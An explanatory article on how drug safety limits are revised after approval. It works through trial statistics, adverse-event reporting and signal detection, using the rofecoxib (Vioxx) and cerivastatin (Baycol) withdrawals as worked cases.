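# How drug safety limits are revised after approval, from label warnings to market withdrawal

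## Why limits on a medicine change after approval

Before a company may sell a new medicine, a regulator reviews the company's trials and decides whether the benefits outweigh the known risks. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its approval is limited to particular conditions at particular doses, which the maker must state, along with the known risks, in the medicine's label. The label here is the official prescribing information, a long technical document written for doctors and pharmacists.

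The limits set on a medicine at approval are provisional because some harms come to light only afterwards, when far more people take it, often for longer. The regulator or the maker may respond by adding a warning, narrowing the medicine's use or ending its sale. When the FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib in 1999, it used the approval letter to warn the maker, the American company Merck, that new safety information might require a revised label. The label of rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was later revised, and sales ended a little over five years after approval.

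### What rofecoxib was for

Rofecoxib was a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen and naproxen. These drugs block cyclo-oxygenase, an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins, which are involved in pain and inflammation. One form of the enzyme, COX-1, helps protect the stomach lining, and the other, COX-2, increases with inflammation. Older NSAIDs block both, and people who take them have a higher risk of stomach ulcers and bleeding. This is a serious drawback for people with osteoarthritis, the most common form of arthritis, who may need a painkiller every day for years. Merck developed rofecoxib to block only COX-2, hoping it would relieve pain equally well and cause fewer ulcers.

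When rofecoxib was approved, the evidence that it was gentler on the stomach was indirect. In two trials, endoscopy found fewer ulcers in patients taking 25 to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day than in those taking 2,400 mg of ibuprofen. But many ulcers that only an endoscope can find heal without the patient noticing them, as FDA (1999) pointed out in its approval announcement. Larger studies would have to show whether rofecoxib caused fewer serious complications, and until then its label had to carry the same stomach warning as other NSAIDs.

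Merck first tried to loosen the limits on rofecoxib. In June 2000 it submitted VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients that compared rofecoxib with naproxen. The FDA reviewers Villalba and Li recorded that Merck submitted the trial to have the stomach warning removed. VIGOR also showed more heart attacks on rofecoxib.

There was already a theoretical reason to watch for heart attacks and strokes. Platelets release thromboxane, which promotes clotting, and prostacyclin opposes it. Researchers working with Merck had found that rofecoxib reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, and the drug did not affect thromboxane. In theory, this could make clots more likely, and so heart attacks and strokes. Merck included the finding in its 1998 application and counted such events in its trials, according to *Rofecoxib FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), the company's briefing for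 the FDA's outside advisers.

### What trials before approval can miss

Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the Senate in November 2004 that about 5,000 patients took rofecoxib in the trials before approval, and that those trials showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. How much trials of that size can rule out depends on the harm.

Take a disease that none of the 5,000 developed. The true risk need not be zero, since the patients may simply have been lucky. If each patient runs a risk *p*, the chance that all *n* of them escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest risk still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

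(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a side effect doesn't occur in any trial patient, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its true rate, with 95 percent confidence, by dividing 3 by the number of patients. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a complication rate of zero. The rule holds for groups of more than about 30. For 5,000 patients, the limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent, roughly one patient in 1,700. If a million people then took the drug, as many as 600 could develop a disease that no trial patient had.

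Even that figure overstates the trials' ability to detect harm, because *n* should include only people who took the drug long enough for the harm to appear. In the trials that compared rofecoxib with older NSAIDs, 3,357 patients started on rofecoxib and 786 remained under observation at twelve months. For a harm that takes a year to develop, the rule gives 3/786, or about one in 260. The comparisons with placebo were even shorter, averaging under three months per patient. The increase in heart attacks and strokes that ended the drug's sale emerged only after 18 months of continuous treatment, according to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers*, published when Merck withdrew the drug.

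Trial patients also tend to be healthier than the people who later take the drug, since investigators often turn away anyone whose other illnesses or medicines could confuse the result. Rofecoxib's early trials fit this pattern only loosely, since more than half of the rofecoxib patients in the placebo comparisons had at least one risk factor for heart disease, and 7.7 percent already had symptoms of diseased arteries. A more important exclusion came in VIGOR, where Merck kept out people who took low-dose aspirin to protect their hearts, because aspirin causes stomach bleeding and would have confused the main result. Kweder acknowledged that this exclusion may have affected the heart findings.

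### Rates, relative risks and confidence intervals

The heart data in Merck's application make a convenient worked example because the numbers are small. Merck combined the results of six trials in a pooled analysis, or meta-analysis. It counted patients who had a serious adverse event caused by a clot, such as a heart attack or stroke. An adverse event is any harm that occurs during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. The comparator, the treatment the drug was measured against, was placebo.

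| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,253 | 711 |
| Patient-years | 516 | 156 |
| Patients with an event | 14 | 4 |

A patient-year is one patient followed for one year, or two patients followed for six months each. A group followed for longer will have more events whichever treatment it takes, so the comparison uses events per patient-year. The rate was about 2.7 events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 2.6 on placebo. The relative risk is the first rate divided by the second, here 1.06. A relative risk of 1 means the rates are equal, and 2 means the rate on rofecoxib is double.

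The figure of 1.06 offers only weak reassurance because it rests on 18 events in all, and two or three more in either group would have changed it a lot. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.34 to 3.23, so the drug could have cut such events by two-thirds or tripled them. Before approval, the FDA's medical reviewers wrote that the small number of events, together with the varying doses and lengths of treatment, made it hard to reach meaningful conclusions, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet's 2004 report *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*.

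Merck had a larger comparison of rofecoxib with the older NSAIDs diclofenac, ibuprofen and nabumetone. On rofecoxib, 34 patients had events in 1,657 patient-years, compared with 16 in 706 patient-years on the older drugs. The relative risk was 0.92, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.67, so a doubling relative to those drugs looked unlikely over the period that the trials covered. But if the older drugs also raise the risk of heart attacks, a similar rate on rofecoxib does not show that it is safe.

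In all these trials, patients were assigned to treatments at random, so any differences between the groups in age, smoking or blood pressure should be due to chance. When doctors and patients choose the treatment, the groups may differ systematically. A difference between groups, other than the drug, that distorts the comparison is called confounding.

### A rare new disease and a common one made commoner

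The rule of three applies to a harm that nobody in the trials suffered, so it doesn't cover heart attacks, which some patients will have whether or not they take a drug.

Suppose a liver disease strikes one person in a million each year, and 10,000 people take a new painkiller for a year. If the drug has no effect on the disease, there will most likely be no cases among them. Two cases would be very unlikely to be chance, and an alert doctor could suspect the drug without a comparison group. Now suppose the drug also doubles the rate of heart attacks, from 1 to 2 per 100 patient-years. The 10,000 users have 200 heart attacks instead of 100, and none of the 200 looks unusual. A doctor whose 68-year-old arthritis patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame the painkiller, and nobody can tell, even later, which 100 patients would not have had one without the drug.

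Investigators can detect such an excess only by comparing rates. By the standard formula, they need about 65 events in total across two equal groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. At a background rate of 1 per 100 patient-years, that takes more than 4,000 patient-years of observation, and Merck's placebo comparison had 672.

An increase in a common disease can be harder to notice than a new disease and still harm many more patients. The confidence interval from Merck's early trials easily allowed for the drug to have doubled the placebo rate, which would have meant about 2.6 extra events a year for every 100 patients. By the rule of three, the upper limit for a new disease that never appeared in the trials was 0.06 per 100, about forty times lower. The trials could therefore more or less rule out a frequent new disease but not a large number of additional heart attacks.

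### From a warning to the end of sale

A regulator that comes to suspect a harm has several steps available, listed here from the mildest to the most severe.

| Step | For the prescriber | For the patient | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | New information on a risk, often with advice on tests or dose | Treatment usually continues, perhaps with closer monitoring | Maker or regulator |
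| Contraindication | An instruction not to use the drug in a defined group | People in that group need another treatment | Maker or regulator |
| Boxed warning | The gravest risks, in a box at the top of the label | The drug remains available, but the risk should weigh in the decision to take it | Maker may propose it; FDA may require it |
| Restricted-use programme (REMS) | In the strictest programmes, certification before prescribing | Possibly enrolment, regular tests or a certified pharmacy | FDA requires it; the maker runs it |
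| Suspension | No prescribing while the regulator reviews the evidence | A change of treatment, perhaps temporary | Regulator; a maker can also pause its own sales |
| Withdrawal | The drug is no longer on sale | A permanent change of treatment | Maker by choice, or regulator by removing approval |

The biggest practical change comes between the boxed warning and the restricted-use programme. Warnings, contraindications and boxed warnings inform doctors, but American doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug outside its label, so these steps work only as far as doctors read and act on them. Restricted-use programmes and the steps after them limit the supply itself.

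More severe steps do not always need firmer proof. Under the FDA's guidance to companies, *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), a warning requires reasonable evidence, but not definite proof, that the drug causes the harm. A contraindication based on observed harm requires a well-established causal link and a risk that clearly outweighs any possible benefit to the group concerned. A boxed warning is usually based on observed harm too, but the FDA allows one for a reaction it only anticipates, for instance from the record of similar drugs. A boxed warning alerts every prescriber without forbidding any use, while a contraindication rules the drug out for some patients.

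Rofecoxib was withdrawn without going through most of these steps. In April 2002 the FDA approved a label that described the excess of heart attacks in the VIGOR trial, changed sections such as precautions and dosage, and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. The label recommended caution for patients with ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart. In its 2011 guidance, the FDA told companies to avoid phrases such as "use with caution" because they are ambiguous, and to give specific advice instead. On the day it approved the 2002 label, the FDA also widened the drug's approved uses to include rheumatoid arthritis. The next change to the heart-related limits was the drug's withdrawal, which the FDA described as Merck's own decision.

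### The Vioxx case in outline

Accounts differ on when the FDA first received results from the VIGOR trial. Senator Charles Grassley said it was June 2000 when he opened the Senate Finance Committee's hearing in November 2004. Merck says it submitted preliminary results in March 2000 and proposed a new label that June.

- November 1998: Merck applies for approval of rofecoxib.
- 20 May 1999: the FDA approves it for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain.
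- March 2000: Merck sends the FDA preliminary results from VIGOR.
- June 2000: Merck submits VIGOR in support of a new label.
- February 2001: the FDA's Arthritis Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, reviews the trial.
- 11 April 2002: the FDA approves a label that includes the heart findings.
- 27 September 2004: Merck contacts the FDA after safety monitors decide to halt APPROVe, a long trial against placebo.
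- 30 September 2004: Merck withdraws rofecoxib worldwide.

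## Reports of suspected harm from doctors and patients

After a medicine goes on sale, the first person to suspect a new harm is often a doctor or a patient. If either of them reports it unprompted to the regulator or the maker, this is called a spontaneous report. Such reports can arrive within weeks of a launch and can concern any patient, including the old and ill people whom trials tend to leave out. Their major weakness is that nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.

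### From the clinic to the database

Suppose a woman starts a new medicine, and three weeks later her muscles ache and her urine turns dark. If her doctor suspects the medicine, either of them can report it without proving the link. The European Medicines Agency's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) advises reporting a suspected side effect even if the cause is unclear or the package leaflet already lists it.

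In the United States, doctors and patients can report suspected harm directly to the FDA through its MedWatch programme. They can also tell the manufacturer, which must pass the report on. If the reaction is serious and the label does not mention it, the manufacturer must send an expedited report, according to the Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*. Reports contain whatever the sender knows about the patient, the drugs, the dates and the outcome. Each reaction is coded with a term from MedDRA, a standard dictionary, so that analysts can count reports of the same condition together even when they describe it in different words.

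From 2012 until early 2026, the FDA collected reports of suspected harm from drugs in its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). It received more than two million of these reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011 (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*). On 11 March 2026 the FDA moved the data to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The FDA intends AEMS to replace seven databases, which together handled about six million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, medical devices, foods and other products. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of once a quarter.

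The FDA planned for AEMS to cover every product it regulates by the end of May, but in late 2026 it still described the system as being implemented. The launch did not change companies' reporting duties, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The firm also warned clients that easier searching would lead more outsiders to misread the data.

FDA staff regularly screen the reports for signals, which are information suggesting that a drug may cause a harm, strong enough to justify investigation. Since 2007 the law has required the agency to publish new potential signals every quarter. A listing means only that the FDA is evaluating the possible risk, according to the agency's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. The evaluation may end with no action, a label change, a restricted-use programme or a withdrawal.

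National authorities also send reports to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which has collected reports since 1968. By 2010 it held more than nine million reports from over 100 countries.

### Judging a single case

An assessor reading the report on the woman with aching muscles checks when the symptoms began and whether they eased after she stopped the drug, a test known as dechallenge. If the symptoms came back when she took the drug again, that is a positive rechallenge, which is strong evidence that the drug caused them. Doctors rarely try rechallenge after a serious reaction because it could injure the patient again. The assessor also looks for other causes, such as an infection or another medicine.

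The Naranjo scale assigns points to these considerations through ten questions. A total of 9 or more rates the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 a "probable" one, 1 to 4 a "possible" one and 0 or less a "doubtful" one. The table scores the woman with the muscle injury and an invented 68-year-old who has a heart attack while taking a painkiller for arthritis. It leaves out five questions, such as the one on drug levels in the blood, which score 0 because the reports don't contain the answers.

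| Question | Muscle injury | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Did it begin after the patient took the drug? | Yes, +2 | Yes, +2 |
| Did it improve after the patient stopped? | Yes, +1 | Cannot tell, 0 |
| Did it return when the patient restarted? | Not tried, 0 | Not tried, 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | No, +2 | Yes, −1 |
| Did a test confirm it? | Yes, +1 | Yes, +1 |
| Total | 6, probable | 2, possible |

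Even if the painkiller did cause the heart attack, the score would stay at 2, because the patient's age alone could explain the heart attack and stopping the pill would not reverse it. The scale therefore works much better for unusual reactions than for common diseases.

Real reports are also messier than these two. Lopez and colleagues had experts assess 215 American reports, which contained 1,562 drug-reaction pairs, about seven per report, because many patients took several drugs or had several symptoms. Reports also often leave out important test results. *Statin-Associated Rhabdomyolysis* (Ardati, Stolley and colleagues, 2005) reviewed American reports of severe muscle breakdown in patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol, and found that 28 percent gave no level for the muscle enzyme that doctors use to diagnose the condition.

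Assessors therefore word their conclusions cautiously. In 2026 the FDA said that Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, had "possibly" or "probably" caused dozens of liver injuries, according to KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*.

### Counting reports against each other

With millions of reports, analysts can also look for patterns that no single case would show. They usually check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all other drugs. Statisticians call such an excess disproportionate reporting. Here is an invented example for a new drug and liver injury, in a database of one million reports.

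| | Reports with liver injury | Reports without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 4,995 | *d* = 994,005 | 999,000 |

Each report counts once, so a report of liver injury and a rash goes in the first column only. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 2.0% / 0.5% = 4.0

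The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds instead of the shares, and for a rare reaction the two come out almost the same:

ROR = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) = 4.1

Its 95 percent confidence interval comes from a short formula:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)] = 2.6 to 6.3

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from 1/*a*, because there are only 20 reports in that cell.

Analysts commonly treat a pair as a signal if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and here it is 45. Another common rule requires three reports and an ROR whose lower limit is above 1. The invented drug meets both rules, which appear in *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, an analysis of FAERS reports on a group of heart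 and blood-pressure drugs.

These ratios become unreliable when the counts are tiny. The FAERS extract that Lopez and colleagues sampled included 4,668 drugs and 9,168 reaction terms, or nearly 43 million possible pairs. For most pairs, the expected number of reports is close to zero, so one or two stray reports can produce a very large ratio. The software article *pvEBayes* (2025) gives the example of two reports where chance would predict 0.01, which makes the raw ratio 200.

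In 1999 the statistician William DuMouchel published a remedy, the gamma-Poisson shrinker. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) presents it as a good example of how to borrow information across many small samples. Let *E* be the number of reports expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated, and λ the factor by which the true reporting rate exceeds that. The observed count *n* then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events, with mean λ × *E*. The analyst first uses the whole database to estimate how λ varies across drug-reaction pairs. It is close to 1 for most pairs and higher for a small minority. The analyst then estimates λ for each pair by combining this general pattern with the pair's own count.

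DuMouchel's method describes the pattern with a mixture of two gamma distributions, which it fits to the data. A single gamma distribution with a mean of 1 is enough to show the effect. With the shape I have chosen for it here, the estimate is

λ ≈ (*n* + 2) / (*E* + 2)

This has the same effect as adding two reports to both the observed and expected counts for every drug-event pair. The new drug's expected count is 1,000 × 5,015 / 1,000,000, or about 5.

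| | Reports | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunken estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stray reports | 2 | 0.01 | 200 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| New drug and liver injury | 20 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The lower bound is the 5th percentile of the range of likely values for λ, so under the model λ has a 95 percent chance of being higher. Analysts call it the EB05, and the usual threshold for a signal is 2, according to *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025). The new drug's EB05 just reaches 2, while the EB05 for the pair with the raw ratio of 200 is well below it. The threshold is a convention, and a regulator may reasonably investigate a drug with a lower EB05 when the reaction is often fatal.

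### Why reports give no rate of harm

A PRR of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of liver injury, because the PRR is calculated from the number of reports on the drug, not the number of patients who took it. If doctors sent in another 1,000 reports of nausea on the new drug, liver injuries would make up only 1 percent of its reports and the PRR would fall from 4 to 2, although the risk of liver injury would not have changed.

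The 20 reports do not give a rate either. If doctors report one case in 20 and 100,000 people have taken the drug, the true number of injuries is 400, or 4 per 1,000 patients. If they report half the cases and a million people have taken it, the number is 40, or 4 per 100,000. These rates differ a hundredfold, and nobody can tell from the database which is right. The FDA tells users of its public dashboard that reports cannot establish how often a reaction occurs, that some reports are duplicates, and that nobody has verified the information in the reports.

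*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) cites research showing that physicians seldom report drug reactions, even those that put patients in hospital. The proportion they report also changes over time. The United Arab Emirates' drug regulator received 5,122 reports in the first nine months of 2026, 16.7 percent more than a year earlier. It warned that the increase could reflect greater awareness and easier reporting, and did not necessarily mean that medicines had become more dangerous, according to Gulf News' *Taking medication?* (2026).

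Publicity about a suspected harm can have a much larger effect than that, as the reports on rofecoxib show.

### Rofecoxib: the reports came after the withdrawal

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, examined when reports in VigiBase would have revealed the link between rofecoxib and heart attacks. They calculated the EB05 for each quarter up to the end of 2010, using a threshold of 2.

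In the fourth quarter of 2003, VigiBase received its first report naming rofecoxib as the suspected cause of a heart attack. By then the drug had been on sale for more than four years, and its American label had described the VIGOR heart findings for about eighteen months. The EB05 crossed the threshold, at 2.94, in the fourth quarter of 2004, which began the day after Merck withdrew the drug.

Most of the reports came even later. VigiBase eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks on rofecoxib, and 2,260 (93 percent) of those heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal. The EB05 rose to 48.3 in the third quarter of 2006, when nobody had been able to buy the drug for almost two years, so the increase can't reflect a change in the drug's effects. Patadia and colleagues attribute it to publicity, and suggest that the withdrawal may have reassured doctors who already had suspicions.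 They also wonder whether lawyers encouraged patients to report old heart attacks, but did not test this.

The study probably overstates how little the reports showed before 2004. Its search covered the MedDRA terms for acute heart attack, silent heart attack and signs of poor blood supply on a heart tracing. It left out "myocardial infarction", the ordinary medical name for a heart attack, which has its own MedDRA entry. A wider search might have found earlier reports, and perhaps an earlier signal. VigiBase is also only one of several such databases, and reports can take time to reach it.

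Still, early reports were bound to be scarce because heart attacks are so common, especially since rheumatic disease can itself raise the risk. The same researchers found an association as early as 2000 in European health records, which do not depend on anyone suspecting a drug.

### Cerivastatin: a few reports were enough

The German company Bayer launched the statin cerivastatin in the United States in February 1998 under the name Baycol. In rare cases, patients on statins develop rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle cells that can lead to kidney failure and death. In the long trials of four other statins, there were 5.3 cases per 100,000 patient-years on the drugs and 3.3 on placebo, so an ordinary doctor might never see a case.

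The history comes mainly from Psaty, Furberg and colleagues (2004), in *Potential for Conflict of Interest*, who used published studies and internal Bayer documents that became public in a Texas lawsuit. About 100 days after the launch, Bayer had seven reports of rhabdomyolysis or similar muscle damage. Six came from the United States, and five of those six patients were also taking gemfibrozil, another drug that lowers blood fats. Only about 1.5 percent of all cerivastatin users took both drugs. If gemfibrozil had made no difference, the chance of finding it in at least five of six patients would have been

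6 × 0.015⁵ × 0.985 + 0.015⁶ ≈ 1 in 220 million

Doctors may have been more likely to report a muscle injury in a patient taking both drugs, since gemfibrozil had already caused problems when taken with an older statin. That seems unlikely to explain so large an excess. Psaty and colleagues argue that Bayer could have tested the interaction within weeks, using a three-day study of drug levels in the blood. When other researchers did such a study in ten people, gemfibrozil increased the body's exposure to cerivastatin by an average of 559 percent.

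Cerivastatin was also more dangerous on its own. Reporting databases don't record how much a drug is used, so FDA scientists compared the number of reports of deaths with the number of prescriptions.

| | Cerivastatin | Five other statins |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal rhabdomyolysis reports | 31 | 42 |
| Prescriptions | 9.8 million | 474 million |
| Fatal reports per million prescriptions | 3.16 | 0.09 |

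The reporting rate for cerivastatin was 36 times higher, with a confidence interval from 22 to 58. When the scientists left out patients who had also taken gemfibrozil, the rate was still 10 to 50 times higher than for each of the other statins.

In an article that Bayer submitted to the same journal, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania argued that such reports were too piecemeal for reliable comparisons between drugs. He thought the system had worked, because Bayer withdrew cerivastatin promptly once rigorous studies had shown the risk, according to Science News' *Dangerous Practices*. His objection is strong when the difference between two drugs is small. Psaty and colleagues themselves say that biases make reporting ratios of up to 2 or 3 hard to interpret. But for under-reporting alone to explain a ratio of 36, doctors would have had to leave unreported at least 35 of every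 36 deaths on the other statins, even if they had reported every death on cerivastatin. Later cohort data also showed a high risk among patients who took cerivastatin with a fibrate, the class of drugs that includes gemfibrozil. Their rate of rhabdomyolysis was about one case per ten patient-years, according to Relias Media's *Pharmacology Watch*.

Bayer mentioned the early cases in the label in July 1998 but did not forbid the combination until December 1999, more than 18 months after the first seven reports. Prescribing changed little even then. Patients who took both drugs made up 63 percent of confirmed rhabdomyolysis cases in the six months to August 1999 and 62 percent between March and July 2000.

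By then Bayer's own scientists had compared cerivastatin with atorvastatin, a statin approved at about the same time. Among patients not taking gemfibrozil, they found that the reporting rate was 20 times higher for cerivastatin. In July 2000 the FDA approved a dose twice as large as the previous maximum. Bayer withdrew the drug in August 2001.

Psaty and colleagues found no evidence that Bayer had given the comparison to regulators, doctors or patients, but they had only the documents from the lawsuit to go on. Bayer replied that it had kept the FDA fully informed and that an FDA audit had found no deficiencies in its safety reporting, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Responds to JAMA Studies on Cholesterol Drug Baycol, Reviews Records*.

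### When reports are enough

Case reports have been the evidence behind about seven in ten safety withdrawals, by the count of Onakpoya and colleagues, so cerivastatin was not unusual. Psaty and colleagues think reports work best for harms that are rare and serious, appear early in treatment and are unrelated to the disease the drug treats. Rhabdomyolysis on cerivastatin met all of these conditions. The first American patients whose length of treatment Bayer knew fell ill within 15 to 28 days, and high cholesterol does not destroy muscle.

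How much proof a regulator needs also depends on what patients would lose if the drug were withdrawn. Five other statins were on sale, and unlike several of them, cerivastatin had never been shown to prevent heart attacks, so patients would have lost very little if sales had stopped on a strong suspicion of harm.

Reports can also justify a pause while researchers look for better evidence. Between September 1998 and July 1999, American authorities received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in infants given a new rotavirus vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended postponing its use, and the manufacturer stopped selling it. A large study later confirmed the link.

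Heart attacks in people taking a painkiller meet almost none of these conditions. They are common in this group and may come only after months of treatment. Even if doctors reported every heart attack, a drug that doubled the risk would have a reporting rate only about twice that of a similar drug, a difference that Psaty and colleagues consider hard to interpret.

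## Two randomised trials of Vioxx: VIGOR and APPROVe

Two randomised trials, whose evidence did not depend on a doctor suspecting the drug, largely settled the argument over whether rofecoxib harmed the heart. VIGOR compared rofecoxib with another painkiller, and Merck ran it mainly to show that the drug was gentler on the stomach than older NSAIDs. APPROVe compared rofecoxib with placebo, and Merck ran it mainly to show that the drug prevented bowel polyps.

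### Fewer ulcers and more heart attacks in VIGOR

The VIGOR trial enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day, and the other half took 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug. The naproxen dose was common, but the rofecoxib dose was twice the highest that the FDA had approved for long-term use.

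Merck planned to stop VIGOR once there were at least 120 confirmed stomach events (perforations, obstructions, bleeding, or ulcers that caused symptoms), at least 40 of those events were complicated, and the last patient to join had been treated for six months. The trial met these conditions in March 2000. The median patient spent nine months in the trial, and nobody spent more than 13.

Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen*, reported 2.1 confirmed stomach events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 4.5 on naproxen. They also reported heart attacks in 0.4 percent of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1 percent on naproxen. Fuller counts came out later. The table's stomach events come from *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, by the FDA's statistical reviewer, Li; the clotting events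 from Merck's 2005 briefing, *Rofecoxib FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*; and the heart attacks from *Expression of Concern*, by Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005).

| Patients with an event | Rofecoxib (4,047) | Naproxen (4,029) | Relative risk (95% interval) | Rofecoxib compared with naproxen, per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach event | 56 | 121 | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.64) | 24 fewer |
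| Complicated stomach event | 16 | 37 | 0.43 (0.24 to 0.78) | 8 fewer |
| Serious clotting event | 45 | 19 | 2.38 (1.39 to 4.00) | 10 more |
| Heart attack | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) | 6 more |

Each complicated stomach event is also counted in the row above, and the clotting events include the heart attacks. Patients on rofecoxib had 21 fewer perforations, obstructions or severe bleeds than those on naproxen, and 26 more clotting events. Twenty-two patients died on rofecoxib and 15 on naproxen, too few for a firm conclusion about deaths.

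Li accepted that the stomach benefit over naproxen was real but doubted that it could support a claim against NSAIDs in general, since nobody had shown that naproxen was the mildest of them. Dropouts were also a worry, because more than 2,100 patients left the trial for reasons other than a stomach event, about twelve times the number who had one. More patients left because of digestive complaints on naproxen (9.2 percent) than on rofecoxib (6.6 percent). If some of those patients were about to develop ulcers, the trial understated the harm from naproxen.

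### Did rofecoxib harm, or did naproxen protect?

VIGOR had no placebo group because few people with rheumatoid arthritis could go nine months without a painkiller. Its results show only how rofecoxib compared with naproxen. Rofecoxib may have raised the risk of clots, naproxen may have lowered it, or both may be true.

Merck argued that naproxen had lowered the heart attack rate in the VIGOR patients who took it. Aspirin prevents heart attacks by blocking COX-1 in platelets, which then cannot make thromboxane. With most other NSAIDs, this effect fades as the drug leaves the blood. Naproxen has a half-life of about 17 hours, so two 500 mg doses a day may affect platelets much as aspirin does, at least in some people, according to the review *Mechanistic and Pharmacological Issues of Aspirin as an Anticancer Agent*.

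Merck's 2001 briefing for the FDA's advisers, *VIOXX Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research Study (VIGOR)*, described laboratory studies in which naproxen reduced blood clotting all day. It added that VIGOR patients on naproxen had more bruises and nosebleeds than those on rofecoxib, as expected if their blood clotted less easily. In Merck's other trials, including two in about 2,000 people with early Alzheimer's disease, patients on rofecoxib did not have significantly more clotting events than patients on placebo or on NSAIDs other than naproxen.

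Some protection from naproxen was therefore plausible. Whether it could have been large enough is a matter of arithmetic. Let *r* be the risk on rofecoxib and *n* the risk on naproxen, each as a fraction of the risk on placebo. VIGOR measured only the ratio of the two:

*r* / *n* = 2.38 for serious clotting events

If rofecoxib did not affect the risk of clotting events, naproxen must have cut that risk to 1/2.38, or 0.42, of its usual level, a reduction of 58 percent. The same calculation for heart attacks gives a reduction of 80 percent. By comparison, high-risk patients who took aspirin or similar drugs in pooled trials had about a third fewer non-fatal heart attacks and about a quarter fewer serious vascular events.

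| | Reduction needed from naproxen if rofecoxib was harmless | Range, from the confidence interval | Aspirin's reduction in high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 80% | 40 to 95% | about 33% |
| Serious clotting events | 58% | 28 to 75% | about 25% |

To explain the gap between Vioxx and naproxen in VIGOR, naproxen would have had to work more than twice as well as aspirin. Chance may have exaggerated the gap, but even the low end of each range is above aspirin's effect, though only just for clotting events. Aspirin also prevents less in people without known heart disease, and most VIGOR patients had none.

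If naproxen protected against clots as well as aspirin does, the risk on rofecoxib would be about 1.8 times the risk on placebo for clotting events (2.38 × 0.75) and about 3.3 times for heart attacks (5.00 × 0.67). VIGOR's figures are compatible with some protection from naproxen, but hard to explain without some harm from rofecoxib. The Alzheimer's trials are weaker evidence against such harm than they first appear, because those patients took 25 mg a day, half the VIGOR dose.

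A long comparison of naproxen with placebo would have been the direct test. ADAPT, a trial meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease, included such a comparison, but its organisers stopped it early. The cardiologist Steven Nissen argued in *ADAPT* (2006) that the way they stopped it made the data impossible to interpret reliably.

### Thromboxane, prostacyclin and the case for harm

Rofecoxib reduces prostacyclin, which opposes clotting, and this could also explain why it did worse than naproxen. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clotting, while prostacyclin seems to depend largely on COX-2. Low-dose aspirin therefore reduces mainly thromboxane, and rofecoxib reduces only prostacyclin. Naproxen blocks both enzymes, so it reduces both substances.

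If this theory is right, patients on rofecoxib should have more clots than patients on naproxen even if naproxen does not protect anyone. Naproxen also reduces prostacyclin, which may cancel out its aspirin-like effect on platelets. That would explain why people who take it do not seem to have fewer heart attacks than people who take nothing. The theory therefore predicted the result of VIGOR but did not show how much of the difference between the groups was due to each drug.

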